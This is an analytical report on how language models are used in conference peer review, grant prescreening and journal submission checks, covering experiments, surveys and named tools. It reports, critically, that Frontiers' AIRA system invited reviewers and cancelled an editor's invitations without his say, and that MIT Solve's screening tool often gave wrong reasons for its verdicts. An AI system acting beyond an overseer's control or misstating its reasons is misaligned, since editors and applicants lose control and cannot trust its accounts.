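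The other experiment randomised reviewers who would accept either rule and whose assigned papers all permitted assistance. The organisers put 1,008 of them under the ban and 912 under the permissive rule. Because 940 papers received at least one review from each group, Kim and colleagues could compare reviews of the same paper, which removes the differences between papers that the other design leaves to chance. Scores differed by 0.002 points on average, and confidence by 0.004. Reviewers under the permissive rule wrote 199 more characters, about two sentences, and this time the area chairs' ratings showed no advantage for either group.

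A conference choosing between these two rules can therefore expect similar average scores and a similar acceptance rate under either. This weakens the argument for the ban that limited assistance would inflate scores, and equally the claim that such assistance makes reviews much better.

### What reviewers said they did

In July 2026, after the conference had made its decisions, Kim and colleagues received 1,486 replies to an anonymous survey, 1,311 of them from reviewers. Half of these reviewers had used a model. Among those under the ban, 22.5% admitted using one. Under the permissive rule, 91.5% used one, and 36.5% reported at least one use that the rule explicitly prohibited.

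The forbidden uses were close to the central work of reviewing. Of the reviewers under the permissive rule, 24.2% had brainstormed feedback or questions with a model, 16.2% had used one to draft an outline or part of the review, and 14.8% had asked it for strengths or weaknesses. Those who acknowledged inappropriate or borderline use often blamed the workload or said they didn't know what was allowed. One wrote that a model may sometimes have influenced them "to change the final judgment".

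The true rates could well be higher. Fewer than one in ten reviewers replied, and winners of the conference's top reviewing award were overrepresented, although reweighting for awards barely changed the results. The survey also left out reviewers whom ICML had already caught, and 497 of their papers were rejected because of the violations, according to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. Some people will also prefer to keep quiet even in an anonymous survey.

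In the survey, about 76% of reviewers who had used a model said it saved them time, and as many said it improved their reviews. More than half felt more confident in their evaluation. But reviewers in the experiments were no more confident under the permissive rule than under the ban, and area chairs saw little or no improvement in quality. The time savings are also uncertain, because the survey shows only that reviewers believe they saved time. Chen and colleagues describe earlier research in which reviewers found it easier to express their judgements with ChatGPT but took just as long overall, because they had to check what it wrote. If models do save time, that helps unpaid reviewers with many papers to read, even if the reviews are no better.

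Assisted review also depends on the reviewer taking responsibility for the result. Of those who used a model, 82.6% said they would stand behind every substantive claim in their reviews, so about one in six had doubts about something they had submitted. The model isn't necessarily the cause, because Kim and colleagues didn't ask reviewers who worked without one, and some of them may also have had doubts. But both of ICML's rules require reviewers to promise full responsibility, and that promise doesn't guarantee that they believe every claim they submit.

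Neither rule covered area chairs, who received no specific guidance on models. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 46.9% had used a model for their duties. Among the 72 who described how, nearly half had used it to synthesise reviewers' views. This may matter more than using a model to polish a review, because an area chair's synthesis feeds directly into the recommendation. A model that understates one reviewer's fatal objection could affect the outcome even if every reviewer had worked without one.

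### Why equal scores don't settle the matter

In the ICML experiments, Kim and colleagues randomised the rule on using models, but many reviewers didn't follow it. Some under the ban used models, and a few under the permissive rule didn't. Both groups therefore contain users and non-users, which dilutes any effect that use might have on a reviewer's scores, so the experiments don't prove that there is no effect.

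The size of this dilution depends on how far the rule changed reviewers' behaviour. Kim and colleagues ran 500 reviews from each group of randomised reviewers through Pangram, an AI-text detector. It classified 48.2% of reviews under the ban and 35.4% of those under the permissive rule as human-written. The rule did change behaviour, as Kim and colleagues stress, but by this measure it changed only about 13 reviews in 100.

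Suppose using a model for the writing raises a reviewer's score by half a point on the six-point scale, which would be a serious bias. If the rule changes whether reviewers use a model in 13% of reviews, the average score rises by 0.13 × 0.5, or about 0.065 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −0.067 to 0.071, so the experiment can't rule out a half-point bias.

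The survey leads to a different answer. Reported use of any kind was 69 percentage points higher under the permissive rule. If any use raised a score by half a point, the average would be about 0.35 points higher under that rule, and Kim and colleagues would certainly have seen it. The two calculations concern different behaviour, since a detector can't pick up a reviewer who asks a model to explain a definition and then writes the review alone. Detectors also make mistakes, and the survey covered volunteers rather than the randomised reviewers. With those reservations, the experiment is fairly good evidence that the most common kinds of help don't shift scores much on average, but weak evidence about reviews that a model largely wrote.

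Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. If models made reviewers kinder to weak papers and harsher on strong ones, the mean score could stay at 3.3 while the ranking got worse. Two groups can also have the same acceptance rate even if one contains more mistaken decisions. Kim and colleagues had no independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance. They measured review quality by the ratings of area chairs, who may prefer a fluent review whether or not its criticisms are correct. Finding out whether reviewers who use models give higher scores, and to which papers, requires data on the reviews themselves.

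NeurIPS designed its own 2026 experiment to measure more directly how using a model affects reviewing. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work unassisted, with an open-ended model or with a model that gives more structured guidance. Because the assignment varies by paper, researchers can compare the same reviewer's assisted and unassisted work. The model is built into the reviewing site, which should make it easier to find out what reviewers ask it. However, reviewers assigned to work unassisted could still open ChatGPT in another window, and the ICML survey suggests that some will.

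## The case for a machine sift of grant applications

Unlike helping reviewers write better reviews, a machine sift would reduce the number of reviews a funder needs. Its supporters argue that experts are scarce and most applications fail anyway, so a model should remove or rank the weakest before anyone spends time reviewing them.

UKRI funds half as many grants as it did seven years ago and receives over 80% more applications, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. So an application's chance of success is little more than a quarter of what it was. AI-assisted writing may explain part of the rise in applications, but Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, also blames tighter finances, which leave researchers with fewer schemes to apply to.

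A sift helps most when many applications are plainly poor, and that may not remain the case. In Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who both study research funding, predict that funders will receive huge volumes of high-quality applications and make "largely arbitrary choices" among them. Finding the weakest tenth would not help a panel much in that situation.

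A funder that forbids its reviewers to use models can still run a sift, because it can keep the proposals on its own servers.

### Three votes and two readers

The best-documented sift belongs to the "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity that funds health research in Spain and Portugal. Its main programme offers up to €1 million over three years, attracts 500 to 700 applications a round and funds about one in twenty. Experts score each proposal remotely from 1 to 8, and about 80 applicants go on to interviews. Some of these experts complained that the foundation often sent them immature proposals. Speaking for the foundation in Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, Bouzón-Arnáiz says of good reviewers that "if they have a big workload they won't do it".

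Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), who helped to build or run the system, describe it in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. The system consists of three classifiers based on language models for biomedical text. The developers trained the classifiers on the full scientific text of past proposals and the scores experts gave those proposals, leaving out personal data. Each classifier puts a new proposal into one of three classes. For the 2023 round, the bottom class meant a predicted score below 5.54 and the top class meant a predicted score above 6.19.

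The system flags a proposal only if all three classifiers put it in the bottom class. Of the 546 proposals in a 2022 trial, 216 were put in that class by at least one classifier, 160 by at least two, and 116 by all three. But the classifiers are likely to share some mistakes, because two of them are versions of the same model, BioLinkBERT, and all three were trained on the same proposals and scores.

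Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then read each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, the proposal goes to the experts as usual. The foundation considers this step both a safeguard and a legal requirement, because EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing.

| Round | Proposals | Flagged | Rescued by a reader | Removed | Share removed |
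|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 | 16% |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 | 13% |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 | 11% |

In the 2022 trial, the foundation ran the sift on live applications without letting it affect any decision. In 2025, the third year of real use, 638 proposals went to the experts and the foundation funded 34 of them, according to Nature.

The readers don't approve every flag, since they rescued more than a third of the flagged proposals in both live rounds. The sift also leaves the experts with most of their work. In 2025 they still had to assess 604 unsuccessful proposals along with the 34 that won, a success rate of 5.3%, compared with 4.8% if the same 34 had won without a sift. The consultancy Technopolis Group points out that the decisive choices in a competitive call are often between proposals in the middle of the ranking, which this kind of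 sift doesn't affect.

### What a random draw would lose

Suppose the foundation had rejected 76 proposals at random in 2025. If those proposals were as good as the rest, about 5.3% of them (34/638) would have won funding, so the expected loss is about four fundable proposals. A funder could therefore truthfully say that its sift lost only four good proposals out of 76 even if the sift were no better than chance, because most rejections are correct when few applications succeed.

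Nobody knows how many fundable proposals the foundation lost in 2025, because the experts never saw the 76. The shadow run is more informative, since all 546 proposals went through the normal process. *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook for research funders by Newman-Griffis and colleagues (2025), reports that the foundation funded one of the 86 proposals the sift would have removed, and that a round usually produces 25 to 33 grants. A random draw of 86 would therefore have included four or five winners on average, and one or none only 2 to 7% of the time.

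The classifiers look even better on their own. None of the 30 proposals that the readers rescued reached the interviews, so the 116 flagged proposals also included just one winner. A random 116 would have included five to seven winners, and the chance of drawing one or none is at most 2%. This is good evidence that the classifiers can recognise proposals that the foundation's experts will reject.

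The results are less favourable to the human check. In the first of the two rounds with published outcomes, the readers rescued 30 proposals, none of which reached the interviews, and missed the one that won a grant. In the next round they rescued 35, one of which reached the interviews but did not win a grant. With about 80 interview places a round, the 65 rescued proposals would have produced about ten interviews if they had been of average quality, but they produced one. The readers might save an excellent proposal in another year, but there is no sign of that in these two rounds.

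The share of fundable proposals that a sift loses also depends on how many proposals it removes. Yusuf suggests that funders could use model scores to find the weakest proposals for desk rejection, even though the best model's ranking had a correlation of only 0.26 with reviewers' average scores. A rough calculation supports this if funders remove only a small share of proposals. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and the fundable proposals are the 5% that reviewers like best, removing the model's bottom tenth would lose about 3% of the fundable proposals, compared with 10% for a random draw. Removing its bottom half would lose more than a quarter of them. The correlation with panel members' average scores was 0.17, which would raise these losses to about 5% and more than a third.

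In September 2026 CRANE, a British cybersecurity research network supported by UKRI, used an AI tool to reject half of the applications to a call for proposals before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After academics protested, CRANE promised to reassess every application, as Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported on 5 October. The tool may have been more accurate than Yusuf's models, but it would have needed to be much more accurate to reject half of the applications safely.

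### The foundation's ethics and its evaluators' doubts

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues assess their system against the European Commission's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which include human oversight, fairness and accountability. They base much of their analysis on the view that a false rejection does more harm than a false pass, which is why the foundation requires a unanimous vote and lets a single doubtful reader overrule it.

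Carbonell Cortés and colleagues are most critical of the lack of an appeal. As of 2024, applicants could not contest a removal or resubmit a proposal in response to the readers' comments. Applicants couldn't appeal the foundation's ordinary rejections either, but Carbonell Cortés and colleagues argue that the sift is different because the readers assess each proposal only superficially and have an incentive to agree with the algorithm. *Funding by Algorithm* adds that the foundation tells applicants about the sift and lets them opt out. The opt-out is a real protection, although applicants have to decide whether to use it before they know the result.

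To appeal, an applicant would also need reasons to dispute, and the system gives very few. To explain a flag, it reruns the classifier on each section of the proposal alone and then on the full text with each section left out. In one published example, the proposal's score rose when the system left out the section on ethical and social issues. An applicant would learn from this which section lowered the score but not what was wrong with it. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call explainability the system's major limitation.

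After the shadow run, the foundation showed the results to the people who had checked the flags. One of their objections was that the classifiers might absorb the prejudices of a small group of reviewers who return every year. The foundation had already looked for bias in its past evaluations, including by gender and geography, and had found no evidence of systematic bias in selection. It accepts that unconscious bias could still get through and is trying to vary the group of reviewers.

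The readers also thought that knowing an algorithm had flagged a proposal would prejudice them, and some wondered whether the foundation should keep this from them. The foundation replied that they would then have to review every proposal in full, which would defeat the purpose. Their worry is reasonable, because two readers confirmed the removal of the proposal that went on to win. But deference to the algorithm can't explain another of their mistakes. The foundation had also mixed in 13 proposals that the classifiers hadn't unanimously flagged, and the readers recommended discarding one of those that later won a grant.

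Many readers doubted that the sift was worth the trouble. Three experts normally review each proposal, so removing 76 in 2025 saved about 228 expert reviews. But two people had to read each of the 122 flagged proposals, which makes 244 shorter readings, and the developers had to retrain the classifiers. The sift saves effort only if those readings are much shorter than expert reviews. The readers suggested that a lottery among the proposals that pass the initial screening would be better. The foundation rejected the idea because about 30% of the proposals that reach its experts are still immature, and a lottery could fund some of them.

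### Learning from past decisions

Because the classifiers learn from past scores, they can flag a proposal just because it is unusual. The winner that the sift would have removed in 2022 was very different from the foundation's usual successes, and its remote reviewers had disagreed because some thought its impact too local. The foundation warns its readers that especially innovative proposals may be flagged for the same reason.

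*AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes how this kind of preference can perpetuate itself. One researcher wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers, but nobody has built a dataset for it or agreed on a measure of success. Another proposes to study a popular English-language system and already has data and preliminary results. A panel can reasonably call the second project more feasible, but if panels always decide this way, nobody will ever build the dataset for the first language. The paper is about funding in general, but a classifier trained on those panels' scores would learn the same preference and apply it before a sympathetic reviewer could object.

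Retraining could make the problem worse. The foundation updates its classifiers every year, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect the examples of weak proposals to include some that the sift removed, even though no expert scored them. If the sift wrongly removes an unconventional proposal one year, the classifiers may treat it as an example of poor work the next year and become more likely to flag similar ones. Human experts are supposed to curate the data, but they may miss the error again.

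Past scores are also an imperfect record of merit. In 2020, interviews moved proposals by an average of 3.79 places in fields of 12, which suggests that the same method would be a poor way to pick winners. But these proposals were finalists, whose scores were probably close together, so the result doesn't show that scores are equally unreliable at the bottom.

The method also needs a long and consistent record of past proposals. The foundation could not extend it to its innovation programme, which had too few past proposals and had changed its format and criteria too much. A new scheme has no record, so its funder would have to prompt a general model instead.

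### A tournament in place of a score

Stanford Impact Labs, a university funder of research on social problems, built a system around general models. Each year, academics, practitioners and staff, many working outside their own fields, shortlist about 15 of the more than 70 letters of interest it receives. The funder's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* explains that asking a chatbot about one proposal at a time gave uneven analysis and no usable ranking.

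The new system first has several models write background reports on each proposal, including a literature review. Another model then compares two proposals at a time and chooses the stronger. After more than a thousand matches, the Elo method, best known from chess, converts the results into a ranking. A proposal gains points when it wins, with more for beating a highly rated opponent, and loses points when it loses. In a pool of 70, a thousand matches would give each proposal about 29 matches, so one odd verdict has little effect. Because every match has a loser, the method also avoids the problem of models giving nearly every submission a high score.

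Stanford Impact Labs tested the system on more than 200 applications from four earlier years. It identified the projects that eventually won funding about as well as the generalist reviewers did, although it would have shortlisted a slightly different set. In the 2025–26 round, it ranked the whole pool and wrote the reports in two days for about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process.

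The test put the models at a disadvantage because a past proposal could normally win only if the generalists had shortlisted it, so the generalists' choices helped set the standard for judging both them and the models. But the test may also have been too easy for the models, since a project funded three years ago may now have a website and publications that a system searching the literature could find. Only a test on new applications, with the system's ranking fixed before anyone makes a decision, would rule that out.

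The $2,800 difference isn't yet a saving either, because Stanford Impact Labs still has people review every proposal and uses the models as an inexpensive extra opinion. In the 2025–26 round, decision-makers saw the models' reports before they settled the shortlist, and the reports included points about borderline proposals that the human reviewers had missed. Staff also used the reports to help choose expert reviewers and prepare interview questions. These uses seem easier to defend than automatic rejection, because a person can check the models' points and ignore any that are wrong.

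### What a model's advice does to the people who receive it

In 2025, MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, let its screening tool make some decisions alone. Screening the more than 2,900 applications by hand would have taken over 190 hours, or about four minutes each, according to MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows*. The tool estimated each application's chance of passing the first screen, then passed the most promising, failed the weakest and referred the rest to staff. This halved the screening time.

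MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that staff later checked 80 of the tool's decisions and agreed with 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that people would have failed. The other two were rejections. On a second look, staff decided that the tool had been right about one and wrong about the other, though they didn't think the wrongly rejected application would have reached the semifinal. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If half of the 80 cases were rejections, one mistake in 40 would be compatible with a true error rate as high as 13%.

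The tool's reasons were much less reliable than its verdicts. In 53% of the applications that both the tool and the staff had failed, staff found at least one of the tool's stated reasons wrong. MIT Solve has therefore held off sending the tool's explanations to applicants. It is considering stricter thresholds, because only 3% of the referred applications reached the semifinal. However, few applications of any kind get that far, and automatic rejection would have removed some of the 27 to 41% of referred applications, depending on the category, that people had passed at the first screen.

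Before introducing the tool, MIT Solve worked with researchers to test how human screeners respond to a model's advice. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) recruited 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, to judge 48 real entries to a health competition. The screeners worked without advice, with only a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and written reasons. Those who received advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the model 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons, and experts were as susceptible as the other screeners.

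More agreement with the model would be welcome if it led to better decisions. A later account of the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), found that screeners given recommendations, with or without written reasons, did better than those given none, but that the reasons brought no further improvement. In the newest version, reported by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. The reasons made screeners more likely to accept the model's mistaken rejections, and so to turn down entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The researchers think screeners relied on the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves.

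This matters for the "la Caixa" Foundation, which wants to explain better to its readers why the classifiers flagged a proposal. Its charts are less persuasive than GPT-4's prose, so the effect may be weaker, but the foundation should test whether explanations help its readers catch mistakes before adding them to the process. The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that a human check makes a sift safe, because the check works only if people are willing to overrule the model when it is wrong.

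### Summaries for the first reader

A model can affect a sift without giving a score or recommendation. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research, is piloting language models in a programme called IGoR (Intelligent Generator of Research). Applicants first send a short "solution summary", and the agency encourages or discourages a full proposal. For the 2026 call, summaries were due on 25 June and full proposals on 13 August.

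ARPA-H's *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews* says that secure models will "organize, summarize, and surface key information" from these documents, while human experts remain responsible for all evaluation and decisions. The agency's *Use of AI tools in ADVOCATE proposal reviews* announces the same arrangement for its programme on AI for heart disease. The ERC, by contrast, doesn't let its reviewers rely on such summaries.

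ARPA-H's promise would still hold if an expert read only the model's version of an application. If that version left out the application's one unusual idea, the expert would have no low score to question and no reason to go back to the original. The applicant could still submit a full proposal, because ARPA-H can advise against it but doesn't forbid it, but they would have to write it knowing that the agency had discouraged them.

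## Machine checks of submissions at journals, conferences and publishers

Journals and conferences also run software on submissions before any reviewer sees them. Some tools are checkers, which test for a definite fact. Others estimate something editors could disagree about, such as whether the work is sound, new or a good fit for the journal.

If a machine check wrongly flags a reference as fake, the author can prove that it is real. A novelty rating is an estimate that can't be verified this way. The result of an AI-text detector is also an estimate, although NeurIPS (2026) desk-rejected 178 submissions to its position paper track after running one.

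### Invented references

Language models sometimes make up references with plausible titles and authors. Computational linguistics conferences now search for these systematically, and are also under heavy pressure to cut their workload. Submissions to ACL Rolling Review, their shared reviewing system, rose from 10,518 in January 2026 to 17,087 in May, according to *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026). Over the same period, the number of qualified area chairs rose by nine, to 1,424.

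In its call for papers, ACL Rolling Review lists "hallucitations" (hallucinated citations) among the common reasons for desk rejection. Reiter (2026) explains in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* that software flags suspect submissions and meta-reviewers then check them by hand. TACL, a journal Reiter edits, is looking for a way to do the same.

ACL 2026, the field's main conference, ran its check unusually late. According to a statement by its program chairs, they used an automated system on the final versions of papers they had already accepted. Senior committee members then examined every flagged citation. They confirmed invented references in over 100 papers and rejected all of those papers. ACL's executive later decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

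These papers had all passed full review, so by the usual definition they were false rejections. The chairs rejected them because they consider an invented reference a breach of ethics, however good the rest of the paper is. Chairs can therefore use a factual check to enforce a rule without predicting what reviewers would think. Such a check should be judged on its accuracy and the fairness of the penalty.

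A check for invented references needs a rule that separates them from real papers cited with errors, such as a misspelt author. EMNLP, another conference in the field, rejected 258 submissions by 1,166 authors in August 2026, according to Paperpal's *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026), a post by a company that sells a reference checker. A submission failed if it cited at least one title that didn't exist, or if half or more of the author names didn't match in at least three references. EACL, the next European conference, has a stricter rule. It will run every bibliography through software from the company GPTZero, and its chairs will verify the references it flags. A single unverifiable reference may get a paper desk-rejected and all its authors barred from the 2027 and 2028 conferences.

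With penalties like these, the human check is essential. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that commercial models such as GPT-5.2, now about a year old, flagged nearly half of genuine citations as invented. CiteAudit, a tool built to detect invented citations, was 97.2% accurate. But if it wrongly flagged 2.8% of genuine references, and its errors were independent, an honest paper with 40 references would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one false flag.

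Checking for hallucinated references may also become less useful. In late November, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) headline suggested that they "may be a thing of the past". If newer models stop inventing references, conferences will lose an easy way to spot authors who didn't read what they submitted.

### Tools at the large publishers

The open-access publisher Frontiers has checked submissions with its AIRA system since 2018. AIRA began with six checks and now runs more than 40 in under two minutes, according to Frontiers' *Getting to know AIRA* (2025). Fifteen of them look for signs of a paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent manuscripts. Others look for plagiarism and manipulated images.

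According to *What is the peer review process at Frontiers?*, the publisher's integrity staff use AIRA's results to screen the manuscript, and then a handling editor can recommend rejecting it. A rejection requires confirmation from a more senior editor, who can instead pass the paper to someone else.

AIRA also gives a paper a "suitability score", with a list of journals where it might fit, and a language score estimating how much copy-editing it needs, according to *‘We’re All Using It’* (Swaak, 2023). Using the language score to plan copy-editing is harmless, but Marie Soulière, a senior manager at Frontiers who also sat on the council of a publication ethics body, warned Swaak that automatic rejection for a low score could disproportionately affect people who aren't native English speakers.

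Springer Nature introduced a quality-checking tool in January 2025, initially at more than 100 journals. It checks 14 aspects of a manuscript, including data availability statements, ethics, clinical trials and possible misuse of the research. The tool alerts editors to papers they may want to hold back from review, and a person double-checks the result, according to the company's *Authors, editors and peer reviewers supported with launch of new AI tool* (2025). Reuss (2025), in *Harnessing AI to power research integrity*, presents the same tool to editors as a quick way to "remove unsound submissions", which is a bigger claim, because a paper can have every required statement and still be unsound.

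Another of the company's tools, Editor Evaluation, goes further towards judging the science. It helps editors "rapidly know if a paper is based on sound science", according to the company's announcement, *Springer Nature embraces AI tools across the publishing process* (2026). The company used it on nearly half a million manuscripts in 2025. The announcement gives no error rate, so we can't tell how often the tool misleads editors.

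One Springer Nature tool seems to come close to rejecting papers by itself. It looks for strange phrases, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", which suggest that an author used paraphrasing software to hide plagiarism. If it finds several, "the submission will be withdrawn", according to Information Today's *Springer Nature expands its portfolio of research integrity tools*. But when the publisher's checker for irrelevant references flags a paper, integrity staff examine it by hand (*New research integrity AI tool added to Springer Nature’s growing portfolio*, 2025).

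Smaller publishers can buy similar tools. Alchemist Review, made by the company Hum, now works inside ScholarOne Manuscripts, which many journals use to handle submissions. According to an announcement by Silverchair, which runs ScholarOne, the tool gives each new submission a "Journal Fit" score based on novelty, scope, rigour and significance. Its dashboard also shows comments on the methods and warnings about retracted or fabricated references. An editor can verify the warnings, but the announcement includes no evidence that the fit score predicts what reviewers would say.

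| Tool | What it examines | What it produces | Who sees the result | Can it reject alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA | Manuscript, and names of authors and possible reviewers | Flags, a language score, suggested journals | Integrity staff, editors and reviewers | No |
| Springer Nature's quality check | Manuscript | Alerts on 14 aspects | Editors | No, a person double-checks |
| Editor Evaluation | Manuscript | An estimate of soundness | Editors | No, the company promises human oversight |
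| Alchemist Review | Manuscript | A fit score, comments and warnings | Editors and editorial staff | No, it informs the editor's decision |
| Reference checks at ACL conferences | Bibliography | A list of suspect references | Chairs | No, chairs confirm the flags |

Even an accurate plagiarism report can lead to a bad rejection. Megan Fritts, a philosopher, told Swaak that a journal had turned down her paper because an automated report showed a 42% match. The matching text was her own doctoral dissertation, which she had uploaded to a database but never formally published. She asked the editors to look again and got no reply. The overlap was presumably real, but a person needed to judge whether it was plagiarism.

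### What changed at *Organization Science*

The management journal *Organization Science* has published the most detailed account of how AI writing has affected a journal's workload. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. It used the detector Pangram to score each paper's abstract, and used the scores to study trends, not to judge individual papers.

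Submissions were 42% higher in the two years up to November 2025 than in the two years up to November 2023. This may understate the change, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the earlier period includes a year of its use. Papers with more AI writing accounted for all the growth, while those with little or none became less common. Some authors would have written the same paper without a model, so models may not have caused the whole increase. The rise in AI-written submissions was larger at business schools that had responded strongly to a 2005 ranking based on publication counts, which suggests that career incentives play a part.

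Abstracts also became harder to read between January 2021 and January 2026. Their scores fell by 1.28 standard deviations on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula that penalises long words and long sentences but doesn't measure the quality of the argument. AI text did better on other measures, with fewer passive verbs, less hedging and more specific detail.

Editors rejected far more of the heavily AI-written papers, probably without knowing how the authors had written them.

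| AI score of abstract | Submissions after ChatGPT | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The 3.2% will probably rise. Of the 144 papers in the bottom row that went to review, 46 had been neither rejected nor invited to revise, presumably because many were recent.

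The gap in desk rejections persisted when Gartenberg and colleagues controlled for readability, the editor and whether the authors all worked in countries where English isn't the native language. But when they compared papers by the same author, AI writing no longer made a significant difference, while poor readability still did. The gap may exist because authors who rely heavily on models tend to submit weaker work, rather than because models make papers worse. However, comparisons within authors use less of the data, so they could miss a modest effect.

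These figures show what a journal would gain by using the detector to screen submissions, though Gartenberg and colleagues don't propose this. Rejecting every paper scored above 70% would have spared reviewers about 6% of the papers they received, but the journal would have lost at least 15 of the 485 papers that it invited authors to revise. A 30% threshold would have spared reviewers 18% of their papers and lost the journal at least 55 of the 485, or 11%. Editors were already removing most of the weak papers by reading them, so the detector would have added little.

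By early 2026, more than 30% of the journal's reviews also showed some AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each reviewer's habits, and found that AI-written reviews discussed theory more and data less. They measured this crudely, by counting words such as "mechanism" and "sample". They found no sign that these reviews changed editors' decisions.

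To cope, the journal raised its number of deputy editors from six to eleven and roughly doubled its senior editors to 60, yet some deputies still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI and existing incentives are producing more research instead of better research. They regard bans on AI use as unrealistic and point out that disclosing it doesn't reduce the volume of submissions. They want universities and journals to change what they reward.

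The machine learning journal TMLR tried interviewing authors, a check that needs no software. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, took ten papers due for desk rejection and asked their authors to talk about them, according to *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. He met authors for seven of the papers. For three papers, the authors couldn't answer basic questions about their own work, such as what a symbol meant. The journal rejected all ten. Because Shah chose papers that were already failing, the trial doesn't show how authors with good papers would do, and few journals could spare an editor for thousands of such calls.

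### Whether the editor still decides

Swaak asked 15 major publishers about their tools in 2023. Five replied, and all emphasised that AI is never the sole decision-maker, though this could be true even if the tool largely determined the outcome.

Reiter says an editor at TACL looks at a paper for 10 to 15 minutes before desk-rejecting it for weak content. Hum's chief executive, promoting Alchemist Review, complains that editors spend half an hour on papers they should have rejected in sixty seconds. A warning about a fabricated reference can save time without making the editor read less carefully, because the editor knows where to look. A low novelty score saves time only if the editor then reads less of the paper, and an editor who just glances at the abstract and agrees has mostly adopted the score.

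TACL has a second editor check every desk rejection except those for formatting, and ACL Rolling Review lets chairs desk-reject a weak paper if two of them agree. In either case, the second opinion would be worth less if both people had first seen the same low machine score, because it would be less independent. Reiter thinks unusual papers are already more likely to be desk-rejected for content, and a score that favoured familiar work would make this worse.

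The best experimental evidence that advice sways screeners, including experts, comes from the health competition that Lane and colleagues studied rather than from a journal. A publisher could test whether its editors respond the same way by hiding the score from a random half of them and comparing the two groups' desk rejections.

The evidence from journals is anecdotal so far, and the most telling case concerns the choice of reviewers. *Neuroscience journal editor resigns over automation concerns* (Singh Chawla, 2026) reports that Michael Okun resigned from *Frontiers in Systems Neuroscience* in June. Okun had invited about half a dozen experts to review a manuscript. Before any of them accepted, the publisher's automated system, AIRA, began inviting other people, and two accepted who in his view had no relevant expertise. The journal told him to ignore them and carry on. When one of the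 experts he had invited accepted, AIRA cancelled the rest of his invitations.

Frontiers' chief executive editor, Frederick Fenter, replied that editors can pause the invitations at any stage, though nobody had made this clear to Okun. He said that a human editor always decides whether to accept or reject a paper, and that Frontiers now finds willing reviewers 30% faster than a year earlier. Another editor told Singh Chawla that AIRA had invited a reviewer after he had decided to reject a paper, but several others had seen no such problems. The case shows that an editor who formally has the final say can still lose control of a step that shapes the decision, because the software invites reviewers unless someone stops it. It doesn't show that AIRA rejects papers.

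### Trade and literary publishing

Some editors choose papers partly for the quality of the prose. Dominic Klyve, who edits *The College Mathematics Journal*, told Swaak in 2023 that he looked for papers that tell a story and didn't yet trust AI to distinguish good writing from great writing. Models have improved a great deal since then. His doubt would matter even more to a literary agent or a fiction magazine, because a checker can verify very little of what makes their submissions worth taking. The evidence from journals and conferences doesn't show which book publishers, agents or magazines let models read unsolicited work, which refuse, or what they tell authors.

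## The case for official reviews written by models

A journal that checks references with software still asks people to judge the research. Supporters of official machine reviews also want a model to write a full critique of every submission. Most would add this critique to the human reviews, but a few would use human reviewers only for difficult cases.

Supporters of official reviews written by models argue partly from what reviewers already do. At ICML, more than a fifth of surveyed reviewers who were barred from using a model admitted using one. Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, call this "shadow AI" and warn that reviewers who privately consult similar models will make some of the same errors. An editor who sees two reviewers raise the same objection may take it for independent confirmation when both got it from ChatGPT. A journal that commissions the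 model's review itself knows what the model wrote, can let authors respond to it and can measure how closely reviewers follow it.

### How AAAI's system worked

AAAI has tried model-written reviews on the largest scale so far. For its 2026 conference, all 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review received one labelled machine review. Biswas and colleagues built the system around OpenAI's GPT-5 and split the work into steps because simply asking a model for a review had given poor results.

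1. **Conversion.** Another model turned each PDF into text with marked-up equations and tables. In early tests, the reviewing model had misread both when it had only the PDF, so GPT-5 received the two versions together.
2. **Five review stages.** GPT-5 examined the paper's story (the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and whether the evidence supports the main claim), then its presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. Each stage could draw on the results of the earlier ones. GPT-5 could run code to check experiments and mathematics, and it could search the web for related work when assessing significance.
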